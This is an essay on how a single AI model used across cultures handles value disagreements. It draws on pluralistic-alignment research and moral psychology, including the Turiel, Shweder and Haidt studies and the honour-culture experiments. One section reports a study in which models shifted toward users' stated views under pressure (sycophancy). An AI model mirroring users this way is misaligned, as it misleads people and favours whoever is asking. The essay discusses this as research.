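# Cross-cultural value disagreements and the behaviour of deployed AI models

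## One model, many cultures: the problem and the terms

Companies that build large AI models offer much the same model to people in nearly every country. Those people disagree about family, authority, sex, religion, punishment and honesty, and ordinary requests for help often involve one of these subjects. Whoever writes the rules for the model's behaviour has to decide which cultural differences it should follow, which it should handle by adapting its advice or setting out several views, and which it should not act on.

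A single request can raise neutral, intermediate and deep differences. Suppose a user asks for help planning a family wedding. The dress may be white or red, and the guests may sit by age or by side of the family. These are neutral differences, matters of convention that both sides regard as such. The couple want forty guests, while their parents want three hundred and a say over the date. How much the parents' wishes should count is an intermediate difference. Cultures may recognise both the couple's independence and their duty to their parents but rank them differently, and a model can plan under either ranking without breaking its floor, the requirements that the rules apply in every culture and do not trade away. Then the user mentions that the bride is fifteen. If the floor protects children from marriage, this difference is deep, because acting on the family's standard would break the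 floor.

The bride's age also changes the rest of the request, because drawing up the same seating plan now helps to marry off a child. The three classes therefore apply to what a user asks the model to do in a given case, not to topics or countries.

In their workshop position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) call nearly the same tiers surface, legitimate trade-off and floor-violating. They place a value in the middle tier when no external benchmark makes one side straightforwardly correct and a model could adopt either side while staying accurate, competent, honest and lawful. Those four properties make up their floor. It does not list protection of children separately, so the case of the fifteen-year-old bride would have to be ruled out indirectly, through the law or the harm done to her. They regard the core of each tier as stable and the boundaries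 as open to argument.

### How a specification reaches a model

A behaviour specification is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave. Examples include OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and Anthropic's constitution. Writing a specification does not by itself change the model. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the document as an interface and leaves its implementation to other means.

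Training is the main one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model towards answers that would score well. The raters' own views about weddings, parents and much else affect their ratings, whatever the specification contains. OpenAI concedes that its released models do not fully match its specification, and gives several reasons: training can lag behind a new version, it can accidentally teach something that contradicts the specification, it cannot cover every case, and a model can generalise from its training in ways nobody intended.

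Developers also steer a model with instructions added to the conversation. OpenAI distinguishes system messages, which it writes itself, from developer messages, which come from the business that built a product on the model (the operator). Users may not know that either exists. A wedding-planning firm could instruct the model to treat the parents as the client, and the bride would never see the instruction. A developer or operator can also use such instructions for localisation, which means changing a model's behaviour for one country or region through training, hidden instructions or filters.

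A default is what the model does when neither the user nor the operator has said otherwise. OpenAI lets users and operators override some defaults, such as truthfulness, only with an explicit instruction. Hints in the context can override others, such as tone. Hard rules take precedence over all defaults, and neither users nor operators can override them.

Defaults strongly influence how a model handles cultural matters, since many users never mention their culture. Kazeev and Phan give the example of a user who asks whether a contract is enforceable without naming a country. The model has to apply some body of law, and if it defaults to American law, that reflects how developers trained and tested it. Similarly, a response to the wedding request that leaves the parents out until the invitations go to print implies a position on their role, even if nobody at the developer considered the question.

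### Values, norms and practices

A model accommodates a local standard when it lets that standard change what it says, recommends or does. But "local standard" can mean several things. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) takes its definitions from social science. A value is an abstract goal that guides people across many situations, such as equality. A norm is an expectation about conduct in a particular setting or role, such as disclosing one's sources. People maintain norms by teaching them and penalising breaches. Moral judgments, such as that lying is wrong, carry a stronger sense of obligation than many everyday norms. It also helps to include practices, which are what people actually do.

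In the wedding example, respect for parents is a value. The rule that the groom's family should visit the bride's before anyone sets a date is a norm, and the visit, with its gifts and tea, is a practice. The practice alone does not reveal the value. Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, observes that societies may act on the same values differently because their conditions differ. One family may honour the parents by asking them to run the wedding, and another by sparing them the work. A model that had learned only the practices would wrongly report a clash of values.

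AI researchers often leave these distinctions out. Dönmez and Falenska reviewed 281 papers on making the behaviour of language models socially desirable. When their annotators labelled what was being aligned in each paper, the most frequent label was "underspecified", and many papers conflated values or morals with the behaviour desired from the system. Without these distinctions, an instruction to "respect local values" leaves unclear whether a model should copy the practice, enforce the norm or serve the value behind both.

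### Disagreement, relativism and tolerance

Arguments about a model's obligations to local culture often treat three separate claims as one: that cultures disagree, that no culture is more right than another, and that we ought to tolerate what others do. A developer writing a specification can accept one of these claims without accepting the others.

The claim that societies disagree about morality is empirical. Philosophers usually discuss a strong version of it, on which the disagreements are deep, widespread and more significant than the agreements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, revised June 2026) notes that even this empirical claim is contested. Relativism is a claim about moral truth, namely that a moral judgment is true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group. Tolerance is a claim about conduct. Wong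 (1998), in *Moral relativism*, defines the strong form of tolerance as the doctrine that it is wrong to judge or interfere with the moral practices of people who hold a different morality.

Disagreement does not entail relativism. In his textbook chapter *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, James Rachels retells Herodotus's story of the Greeks, who burned their dead fathers, and the Callatians, who ate theirs. Each people was horrified at the other's custom. Their disagreement does not show that neither was right, just as disagreement about the shape of the earth does not show that the earth has no shape. Rachels adds that relativism might still be true, even though the argument from disagreement does not establish it.

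Most relativists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, add a second premise to the argument Rachels refutes, which is that reason could not plausibly resolve all fundamental moral disagreements. Fundamental disagreements are those that would remain if both sides agreed on all the facts. The added premise makes the argument a serious one, but an opinion poll cannot show that this premise is true. A developer who learns that two countries differ over parental authority has learned something about the intermediate class, but still doesn't know whether either country is mistaken.

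Relativism also does not entail tolerance. A duty to tolerate is itself a moral judgment, and if moral judgments hold only relative to a group's code, the duty binds only groups whose code includes it. Rachels gives the example of the German invasion of Poland in 1939, which a relativist seems unable to criticise as intolerant if it fitted Nazi ideals. Rachels suggests the relativist could reply that a culture's norms apply only within its own bounds, so the soldiers came under Polish norms when they crossed the border. This reply works less well for the wedding, because a model that a company trains in one country and offers in another is not obviously within any culture's bounds, and the rule does not protect a girl whose own society approves of the marriage.

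There is a further difficulty for anyone who hopes to reach tolerance this way. On the more common form of relativism, the standards that count are those of the person making the judgment. A developer who judged the marriage wrong by its own standards would then be making no error that relativism could point to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers think it a mistake to derive tolerance from relativism. (The dependence fails in the other direction too: someone who believes in universal moral truths can count tolerance among them.)

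A duty of tolerance is usually a duty not to interfere, which is weaker than a duty to assist. A developer could therefore accept the duty without having its model help with every practice it tolerates. A model that declines to write the invitations for a fifteen-year-old's wedding, for example, has not stopped the wedding. But where most people come to depend on one model for their paperwork, a refusal starts to look more like interference.

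### Three ways for a model to be pluralistic

Pluralistic alignment is research on making models serve people with differing values instead of one averaged set of values. People may disagree, for example, about whether a couple's parents should choose the wedding date. Sorensen and colleagues gave this research its standard vocabulary in 2024 by defining three modes of pluralistic alignment.

Under Overton pluralism, the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, political science's term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The definition also allows further top-down restrictions, such as safety rules. The model would set out the case for letting the parents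 choose the date, for letting the couple choose it, and for having them decide together.

A model with steerable pluralism answers a question in a way that faithfully reflects a given attribute, which may be a culture, a school of thought or a single value. If the user asks for advice in keeping with a tradition in which parents set the date, the model gives that advice.

Distributional pluralism is a matter of frequencies. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write it as

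P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g),

which means that the probability of the model M giving answer y to question x should be close to the share of people in a reference group g who would give it. If 60 per cent of the group would leave the date to the parents, so should about 60 per cent of the model's answers. That is useful for simulating a survey. As a way of advising families it is rather strange, since two households with the same problem could receive opposite advice by chance.

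Wu and Bodhwani add that each mode remains undefined until someone says whose preferences count: a whole population's, a country's or a subgroup's. In their survey, 29 papers qualified by naming both a mode and a human reference group. Some papers appear more than once, so there are 38 entries: 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and only 4 for Overton, the mode that seems to suit a family quarrel best. They warn that these counts describe their own search, not the whole field.

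Reviewers disagree about whether the programme includes fitting a model to one user's values. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts this as steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate problem, because predicting what one person wants does not show that a model represents disagreement among many. I think the wedding example supports Wu and Bodhwani's view, since a model fitted to one user's values could answer differently depending on which family member is typing.

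### Why refusing, averaging and mirroring all take a side

The simplest way for a developer to try to stay out of these disagreements might be to have the model refuse anything that touches on contested family matters. Kazeev and Phan point out that refusal satisfies every constraint but leaves the user's problem unsolved, which is why they treat it as a fallback. Refusal would also treat users unequally. A couple planning their wedding alone would get a plan, because nothing in their request looks contested, while a couple whose parents take part would be refused. If the model instead helps with everything except the question of who decides, the decision stays with whoever already holds power in the family.

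Averaging favours whoever chose the population to average over, and then the larger group within it. Even when two communities are the same size, the average can describe neither. In a case adapted from a hypothetical by Wu and Bodhwani, 80 per cent of one community would let the parents choose the date, but only 20 per cent of the other would, so the overall figure is 50 per cent. A model that swapped the two communities' figures would still match the overall figure exactly.

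Developers can also narrow a model's range of answers without intending to. Sorensen and colleagues gave models survey questions before and after alignment training and measured the distance between each model's spread of answers and the public's, where zero means the two are identical. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and from American respondents from 0.36 to 0.52. The distance rose for nearly all the models they tested. These are small models from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that training that rewards what raters prefer can reduce the variation in a model's answers.

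Mirroring, in which the model adopts the outlook of whoever is asking, looks the most respectful of the three policies. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that it looks like pluralism only in aggregate. The model expresses many views across all users, but each user sees only their own. The father gets a plan in which the parents decide, and his daughter, asking separately, gets one in which she does. If the bride is fifteen and her father has the phone, mirroring favours him because he is the one asking.

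Training can push models this way, since raters tend to reward agreement. Vishwarupe and colleagues ran a small test on contested questions, with 198 cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 for GPT-4o. They found that both models shifted towards the user's view and scored low on whether they shifted because of reasons rather than pressure. Newer models have replaced both, and the researchers acknowledge that the scoring requires a judgment about what counts as a good reason.

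Setting out several views is fairer than any of these policies, but like them it leaves the developer with the choice. Sorensen and colleagues allow that pluralism "may never be completely neutral". For this wedding, the developer has to decide whether the range of reasonable views includes the view that fifteen is old enough. If reasonableness depends on how many people agree, that view counts as reasonable wherever enough people hold it, unless the developer decides to exclude it with a top-down restriction. A more capable model would not remove that decision because, as OpenAI puts it, "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethics.

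## Whether a disagreement is about values at all

The same values can lead to different practices, so a developer will misclassify some disagreements unless it first checks what they are about.

Philosophers worked out most of this check while arguing about moral realism, the view that moral questions have objective answers that careful inquiry can discover. Persistent disagreement seems to count against that view. *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (Fitzpatrick, 2014) lists how realists explain it. People may apply the same principle in different circumstances, rely on different information, hold different religious beliefs, protect their own interests or reason badly. Realists can treat disagreements with these causes as superficial. A disagreement is fundamental if it would remain even between informed, impartial and rational people. This test is slightly stricter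 than asking only whether the disagreement would remain if people agreed on the facts.

### The check, step by step

Take the fifteen-year-old bride again. Her family and the developer could differ at any of five layers. The check takes them in this order:

1. Circumstances. Would each side judge as the other does if it lived under the other's conditions? Where a single woman cannot earn a living, parents may see an early marriage as the only protection they can give.
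2. Factual beliefs. Do the two sides expect different results from the act, or hold different beliefs about the world? The parents may think that childbirth is as safe at fifteen as at twenty-five, which is false.
3. Description. Would both sides accept the same account of what is going on? The "wedding" may send the girl to her husband's house next week, or it may be a betrothal after which she lives at home for years.
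4. Ranking. Do both sides recognise the same values but weigh them differently? Both may care about the girl's wishes and about the family's security.
5. Basic principles. Does something count morally for one side and not at all for the other? The parents may hold that a daughter is theirs to give, so that her consent is beside the point.

If the difference disappears during the first three steps, the two sides do not disagree about values. If it remains at the fourth or fifth step, it is fundamental. Most real disputes have parts at several layers, and settling one part may not settle the others. The parents, for example, might accept the medical facts and still insist on the marriage. It also helps to ask who gains, because a father who will receive a bride price has a motive for believing that early childbirth is safe.

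### Infants, cows and a bird on a string

In *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, Rachels discusses infanticide among the Inuit as a case where he thinks the disagreement is not about values. Explorers reported that Inuit families often killed healthy newborns, especially girls. One explorer, Knud Rasmussen, met a woman who had borne twenty children and killed ten of them at birth. Rachels argues that this does not show a lack of affection for children. Mothers nursed each child for four years or more, families moved constantly in search of food, and a mother could carry only one baby in her parka. The men hunted, and many died young. Rachels quotes an estimate that, if girls had not been killed, an average local group would have had about one and a half times as many women as men to provide food. Killing was the last resort, and childless couples often adopted babies whose parents could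 not keep them.

If this explanation is right, families would stop killing infants once food was plentiful. Rachels asserts that they always protected their babies when conditions allowed, but he describes no group whose conditions had improved. Hardship also explains only part of the practice. Girls were killed more often because men did the hunting, and that division of labour was partly a custom. So an explanation from circumstances can be largely correct and still leave something for the later steps to address.

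In his simpler example, about factual beliefs, the members of a poor society will not eat cows, even when they are short of food, because they believe that human souls live on in animals. They and their critics agree that it is wrong to eat a person, but disagree about whether a cow might have a human soul.

Cases that survive both of these steps are harder to find, because most descriptions of other cultures record what people do and leave out the beliefs behind it. Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, saw this problem and lived for a time among the Hopi, a Native American people, as an anthropological observer (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Experimental Moral Philosophy*). *As a Matter of Fact* (Doris and Stich, 2012) quotes his report that Hopi children caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that few survived for long. One person told him,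 "Nobody objects to this."

Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain why Hopi attitudes differed from those of white Americans. The Hopi he spoke to did not think animals were incapable of pain or expect the birds to be rewarded after death. If anything, they considered animals closer to humans than the average white American did. Brandt concluded that the two groups had a "basic difference of attitude", although he warned that ethnography is too uncertain to support much confidence.

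The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams disputes the third step towards this conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* summarises her argument, which she takes from Gestalt psychology. Institutions, remarks and acts have meanings specific to their culture, so an outsider cannot be certain that the two sides are judging the same thing. The meaning of tying a bird to a string might depend on ideas about childhood and animals that Brandt's questions did not cover. Moody-Adams considers this difficulty "insuperable" for anyone who claims to have found an intractable disagreement between cultures.

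The encyclopedia entry sides with Brandt and gives two answers. The first is that patient observation and interviewing can establish a good deal. The second is that if they cannot, those who believe that cultures fundamentally agree lose their evidence as well. The second answer is a fair point in the debate about realism, but it does not show that Brandt was right about the birds.

Her objection applies more strongly to a model than to Brandt. He lived with the people he questioned, while a model often has only a few sentences from one person, who may not hold the majority view in their own community. Such evidence can hardly ever show that a disagreement is fundamental, so a model should be slow to tell a user that it is.

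### Insults in the American South

The evidence on honour in the United States is much more detailed. In a culture of honour, a man loses standing if he lets an insult pass, and he is expected to answer it with violence if necessary. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen trace such cultures to the circumstances of herders living where the law is weak. Thieves can drive off a herd, and a reputation for retaliation helps to protect it. Herding peoples from the fringes of Britain settled much of the American South. Herding has since almost disappeared there and policing has been established, so if the norm persists, present circumstances no longer explain it.

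To see how it might persist, Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues staged an insult in *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor*. The participants were white male students at the University of Michigan, and the researchers classified them as southern if they had spent at least six years in the South. As a student came down a narrow hallway, a man working at a filing cabinet slammed the drawer, bumped him with his shoulder and called him an "asshole". A control group walked down the same hallway undisturbed.

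In the first experiment, with 83 students, observers rated the reactions without knowing where anyone came from. Of the insulted southerners, 85 per cent looked at least as angry as amused, while 65 per cent of the insulted northerners looked more amused than angry. The students then finished a story in which a man keeps making passes at another man's fiancée. In the second experiment, 173 students gave saliva samples before and after walking down the hallway. The researchers measured cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, and testosterone, which they associate with aggression and dominance.

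| Group | Story ends in violence or a threat of it | Average rise in cortisol | Average rise in testosterone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southerners, insulted | 75% | 79% | 12% |
| Southerners, control | 20% | 42% | 4% |
| Northerners, insulted | 41% | 33% | 6% |
| Northerners, control | 55% | 39% | 4% |

The effect was narrow. Insulted southerners were no more likely than others to complete word fragments in a hostile way, to see anger in photographs of faces or to add violence to a story that contained no affront. The researchers expected a stronger reaction when other people witnessed the insult, but did not find one. After the first experiment, ratings of visible emotion gave weak and inconsistent results. The students came from well-off families, and the southerners among them had chosen to study in the North. Cohen and colleagues suspect that a representative sample would have shown a larger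 difference, but they did not test one.

These results are also weak evidence about people's moral views, since a man may be furious at an insult and still think it wrong to hit anyone. Surveys are more direct evidence. According to Cohen and colleagues, white southern men were no more likely than others to endorse violence in general, but they were more likely to approve of it when a man was defending his house or responding to an insult.

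In *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor*, Nisbett and Cohen sent companies letters from an invented job applicant who had killed someone in a conflict over honour. According to Doris and Stich, the victim had boasted in a bar that he was sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and had challenged him to step outside. Other employers received a letter in which the applicant had stolen a car when his family needed money. Among the 112 replies, southern employers were significantly more sympathetic to the killer than northern ones were, but the two regions did not differ over the thief. One southern employer wrote that "anyone could probably be in the situation you were in".

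### Is the disagreement about honour fundamental?

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued in 2008 that the disagreement between northerners and southerners over answering insults with violence is probably about values. In Fitzpatrick's account, they reject each of the realists' other explanations. Being quick to fight does not obviously serve anyone's economic interests, so partiality is an unlikely cause. Northerners and southerners agree about what counts as an insult and do not differ in any relevant religious belief, so factual error also looks unlikely. Nothing suggests that either group is irrational. If two groups with so much in common would not converge, groups with less in common probably would not either. Doris and Stich, who make much the same argument, call their conclusions tentative and accept that some versions of realism do not require convergence.

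In reply, Brian Leiter, and separately Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, question whether the two regions disagree about what is permissible at all. Southerners may disapprove less strongly, or forgive more readily. That reading fits the employers' letters, since people can offer a second chance to someone whose act they condemn. It fits the surveys less well, because southern respondents were also more likely to call a man who failed to fight "not much of a man", which criticises restraint.

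The disagreement may also involve a factual dispute that Doris and Plakias don't address. If Nisbett and Cohen are right about the origin of the norm, it once rested on a belief that an unanswered insult invites worse treatment. Northerners and southerners could agree that a remark was insulting and still disagree about what will happen to a man who ignores it. Evidence could in principle settle that disagreement.

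Fitzpatrick's own reply is that a survey of moral judgments may reveal little about what people would conclude after careful moral inquiry. Much recent work in psychology suggests that most of these judgments are fast, automatic intuitions that owe little to reflection. Demetriou (2014) concedes far more in *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* He rejects the theory that honour norms exist to deter attackers and describes them as rules for competitions over prestige, which makes them radically different from liberal norms. But he thinks this difference supports pluralism, because honour's principles have lasting appeal and are morally plausible in some contexts.

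Other studies may offer clearer cases. Doris and Plakias cite unpublished research in which Chinese and American undergraduates read about officials who frame an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot. The Americans tended to say the officials had acted wrongly, while the Chinese students tended to say they had acted rightly and blamed the townspeople for the man's punishment. Both groups gave similar answers to factual questions about who would suffer. Fitzpatrick observes that both seem to value individual liberty and communal harmony but trade them off differently, which places the disagreement at the fourth step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a possible example of the fifth step, a study in which rural Maya in Chiapas, Mexico, did not judge a harmful act worse than a failure to act that did the same harm, while Maya in a nearby town and Western internet users did.

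So some fundamental disagreement very likely exists, even if the honour studies do not prove it. A developer does not need to settle this question. It only needs to know which parts of a request depend on facts and whether acting on the rest would violate the minimum standards.

### What the model does with the answer

The factual part of a dispute should get the same answer everywhere. A model that tells users in one country that early childbirth is dangerous should do so in every country, in whatever language and tone suits the user. The same holds for questions that are partly factual, such as whether hitting children improves their behaviour. Where evidence has not settled a question, the model should give everyone the same account of the evidence. For example, users in Jaipur and Chicago who ask whether a human soul can live in a cow should get the same information about who believes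 this and what could count for or against it.

The developer then sorts what remains, meaning what the user still wants once the model has dealt with the facts. The user does not have to accept the model's answer first. Being fundamental and being deep are separate properties, and all four combinations occur:

| | Acting on the local standard respects the floor | Acting on it breaks the floor (deep) |
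|---|---|---|
| Not fundamental: agreement on the facts would end it | A family avoids beef because a cow may hold a relative's soul. The model plans meals without beef. | Villagers want to drive out a widow because they think her witchcraft killed a child. The model explains that witchcraft cannot have killed the child, and does not help to drive her out. |
| Fundamental: it would survive agreement on the facts | A couple and their parents agree on every fact about the wedding but not on whose wishes should decide the date. The model can plan under either ranking. | A man accepts that ignoring an insult would cost him nothing else, and still holds that honour requires him to beat the man who insulted him. The model does not help to plan the beating. |

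The villagers and the developer share the relevant value, since both want to protect children from killers. The villagers' request is still deep, because a false belief can lead people with ordinary values to do terrible things. But because the dispute comes from a false belief, the model can offer more than a refusal. It can offer a better explanation of the child's death, which might end the dispute. The couple and their parents might never agree, but helping either side does no serious harm.

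A model cannot ask every user five questions before helping with something like a seating plan. A developer can run the check in advance on subjects that come up often, and have the model ask a question only when the answer would change what it does. For the fifteen-year-old, it may be enough to ask whether she would marry now or only get engaged.

The line between fact and value is sometimes hard to draw. Doris and Stich point out that words such as "insult" and "challenge" both describe and judge an act. Fitzpatrick includes whether a foetus is a person among the non-moral questions that divide people, but many of those who argue about abortion would call it a moral one. A model can use biology to answer when a foetus develops a heartbeat or begins to respond to touch, and those answers should not vary by country. The model should not present a view on whether any of this makes the foetus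 a person as a finding of fact.

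## Neutral differences: conventions a model can follow

Two groups have a neutral difference when their rules solve the same coordination problem and both recognise that their own rule could have been different. Drivers in any country need to agree on a side of the road, for example, but it hardly matters which. Similarly, Britons write the day before the month and Americans write the month first, so 03/04 means 3 April to one and 4 March to the other, but neither thinks the other is doing anything wrong.

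Dates are easy. With most rules it is harder to know whether people regard them as conventions, since they seldom say so.

### Turiel's questions

In the 1970s the American psychologist Elliot Turiel devised a way of finding out, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes in detail. Suppose a pupil calls her teacher by her first name. A researcher asks another child four things:

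- Is it wrong, and how serious is it?
- Would it still be wrong if the head teacher said there was no rule against it?
- Would it be wrong at a school in another country?
- Why is it wrong?

A child who regards the rule against calling teachers by their first names as a convention says that using first names is a little wrong here, but fine elsewhere or if the head teacher allows it. When asked why, the child mentions the rule or good order in class. The same child says that pushing someone off a swing is wrong in every country, even if the head teacher allows it, because it hurts.

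Turiel's scheme uses the answers about authority and place to decide whether a rule is moral or conventional. Seriousness is a weaker guide. In a 2002 conference paper, Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker reported that children stopped distinguishing moral from conventional offences when the two were matched for seriousness.

Dozens of studies found the pattern Turiel predicted, and most children showed it by their fourth birthday. The answers reveal how someone regards a rule, which is a separate matter from whether the rule is right. (The encyclopedia entry complains that researchers sometimes write as if they had shown both.)

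The first-name rule is not treated as a convention everywhere, though. *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) cites a 1987 study by Nisan in which children in traditional Arab villages in Israel gave mostly moral answers about calling a teacher by his first name, and about men and women bathing together.

### The widow's fish

Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller published a larger challenge in the same year. They compared people living around a Hindu temple in Bhubaneswar, in eastern India, with Christians and Jews from a middle-class neighbourhood near the University of Chicago. The participants were adults and children aged five to thirteen, according to *Culture and moral development* (2012), the online edition of a later report on the study. The Indian families were Brahmin or "Untouchable", the top and bottom of the caste order.

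The American and Indian participants both condemned a man who kicks a sleeping dog and treated the offence as moral. They disagreed about an eldest son who has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death, and about a widow who eats fish two or three times a week. The Americans saw nothing wrong with either, while the Indian participants considered both serious offences, and moral ones, judging by their answers to questions much like Turiel's. Shweder and his colleagues concluded that people in Bhubaneswar made little or no use of the idea of a convention.

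Turiel, Killen and Helwig replied that the two groups had not judged the same acts. People in Bhubaneswar believed that the son's meal would deprive his father's soul of salvation. They also believed that fish is a "hot" food, which would arouse the widow and might lead her to have sex, offending her husband's spirit and causing great suffering. On this account, both groups object to harm but disagree about which acts cause it. Turiel and his colleagues also criticised Shweder's questions, which had turned up few conventions even among Americans. Other researchers regularly found many conventions among Americans, so the questions may have been bad at detecting them anywhere.

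The point about beliefs is a good one, but it does not make the widow's diet neutral. Whatever the source of their view, her neighbours do not regard the diet as a convention, so it would be a mistake for a meal planner to treat fish as a matter of taste.

### Offensive acts without a victim

Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) tested the reply in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* by writing stories meant to offend people without harming anyone, and asking participants whether anyone had been hurt. A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans the bathroom with it. A son breaks a promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week. A family eats its dog after a car kills it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. A man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks and eats it.

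The researchers interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Recife in the poor north-east and Porto Alegre in the richer, more westernised south. In each city, they interviewed 30 adults and 30 children from each of two social classes. Besides the question about harm, they asked whether anyone should stop or punish the person. They also described one country where people often do the act and another where people never do, and asked whether both customs were acceptable.

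The figures below are for adults, averaged over the five stories.

| Group | Named someone who might be harmed | Would stop or punish the person | Said one country's custom was bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Recife, students | 41% | 35% | 26% |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 51% | 57% | 64% |
| Porto Alegre, students | 35% | 34% | 29% |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 34% | 63% | 63% |
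| Philadelphia, students | 28% | 19% | 14% |

Class mattered much more than city. Perceived harm cannot explain the gap, because most of the harm people named, such as guilt or illness, was to the person acting, and they named another victim in only 13 per cent of cases. When Haidt and colleagues kept only the answers of people who called an act harmless but offensive, the class difference remained, and respondents in Philadelphia were now more permissive about foreign customs than those in the Brazilian cities.

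People disagreed even about table manners. In one additional story, a man washes his hands and then eats all his food with them. Three per cent of the students in Porto Alegre said that one country's custom was bad, compared with half of the poorer adults in the same city.

The groups differed in more than income. In Philadelphia, all the students were white and all the poorer participants were Black. The researchers recruited the students on a campus walkway and the poorer participants outside a McDonald's. In Porto Alegre, where everyone in the study was white, the class gap was still 35 points on the question about foreign customs.

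Turiel's school replies to this study too, pointing out that people also punish breaches of convention, so wanting to punish an act is weak evidence that they see it as a moral wrong, and that Haidt and colleagues never asked whether an authority could permit the acts. Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014) suspect that some people find it hard to imagine a society with other rules. Participants who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even where everybody had agreed to allow it. The researchers guessed that this might explain the class gap, but they did not test it on richer and poorer participants.

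Berniūnas and colleagues came closer to settling the matter in two later studies. They asked about harm, as Haidt had, and used questions close to Turiel's. Participants still gave moral answers about many acts they called harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the question as open until there is more work of this quality.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "moral". In 1991 Turiel and two colleagues found that a substantial number of American students thought incest was wrong everywhere, regardless of the law, without appealing to harm. The researchers decided to reserve "moral" for clearer cases. A developer needs to know whether people would accept a different rule, and can find that out without settling what counts as "moral". Many people would not accept a different rule about flags, dogs or fish.

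### Harm that an authority permits

Turiel's questions can also make a harmful practice look like a convention. Kelly and colleagues noticed that researchers had nearly always tested harm with schoolyard offences such as hair-pulling. They tested less childish cases on 1,635 online volunteers, most of them in the United States, and each volunteer judged two versions of one story. Five per cent said it was acceptable for a teacher to spank a disruptive pupil when the law and the principal forbade it, and 44 per cent said so when both allowed it. For physical abuse in commando training, the figures were 9 and 58 per cent. About a tenth accepted whipping a drunken sailor when the story was set today, and about half did when it was set 300 years ago.

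Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza repeated part of the study. They found the same result for military training but a much weaker one for the sailor. Only 16 per cent condemned the whipping today but excused it in the past, compared with 41 per cent in the study by Kelly and colleagues. They proposed that people give the full moral pattern of answers when they condemn a harmful act as unjust or as a violation of rights. Stich, Fessler and Kelly reply in *On the Morality of Harm* that this is almost a matter of logic, because anyone who thinks an act violates a right that holds everywhere, and that no authority can suspend, has already answered Turiel's questions.

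Many people answer the question about authority much the same way for spanking at school as for school uniforms. A developer who relied on that question alone would wrongly class both as conventions. Uniforms are arbitrary, but spanking hurts the child under any rule. A change in the law can change whether people accept spanking, but it doesn't make spanking a solution to a coordination problem.

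### Why both sides have to agree

Each of these studies recorded how people regard a rule, and whether a difference is neutral depends on how both groups regard it. A developer that asked only the Chicago participants about the widow would have classified her diet as a matter of personal taste. Their answers were sincere but weren't evidence of how people in Bhubaneswar saw it. People who see a rule as a convention can easily miss that another group sees it as a duty. Of the six groups in the study that included Philadelphia students, the staff of an AI company probably most resemble those students, who were the most permissive.

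It is also worse for a model to mistake a duty for a convention than the reverse, because the first mistake may lead someone to break a vow, while the second leads to a needless question. When a developer is unsure whether a difference is neutral, they should therefore assume that it is not.

A difference stops being neutral if even one group treats it as a moral matter, but that group gains little control over the model and no veto. If a sect holds that writing with the left hand is wicked, the model stops treating left-handedness as trivial when it talks to members, but it still helps left-handed people to write.

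Haidt and colleagues found the sharpest division between classes in the same city, so "side" should not mean "country" here. In *Moral lives across cultures*, the psychologist Cecilia Wainryb, who has worked with Turiel, stresses that people argue with their own culture's norms and sometimes resist or change them. The widow may want the fish, and a model should give her a recipe if she asks for one.

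### Filling in what the user leaves out

With a neutral difference the model has nothing to weigh. It only has to find out which convention applies, and users often don't tell it. Kazeev and Phan suggest inferring the missing context from location, the conversation so far or the language of the question, or, best of all, by asking. They do not rank the first three. A sensible order puts the most direct evidence first:

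1. What the user states. Someone who asks for metric units gets them.
2. The rest of the conversation. A cook who has mentioned cups and a 350-degree oven is using Fahrenheit, even if she writes from Berlin.
3. Language. Spelling, forms of address and decimal commas go with it. It says less about the country, since people write Spanish or English in dozens of them, and it is a poor guide to a user's values.
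4. Location. Travellers and migrants make it unreliable, and some users disguise it.

Some conventions depend on where the user is, and for these a model should give the user's location priority over their language. A Portuguese speaker in Berlin who needs an ambulance needs the German emergency number.

Kazeev and Phan make one exception to following the user's conventions. They exclude imperial units, perhaps jokingly, as "an offense against science and common sense". But both sides know that units are conventions, so the difference is neutral, and a cook whose oven dial shows Fahrenheit needs the temperature in Fahrenheit.

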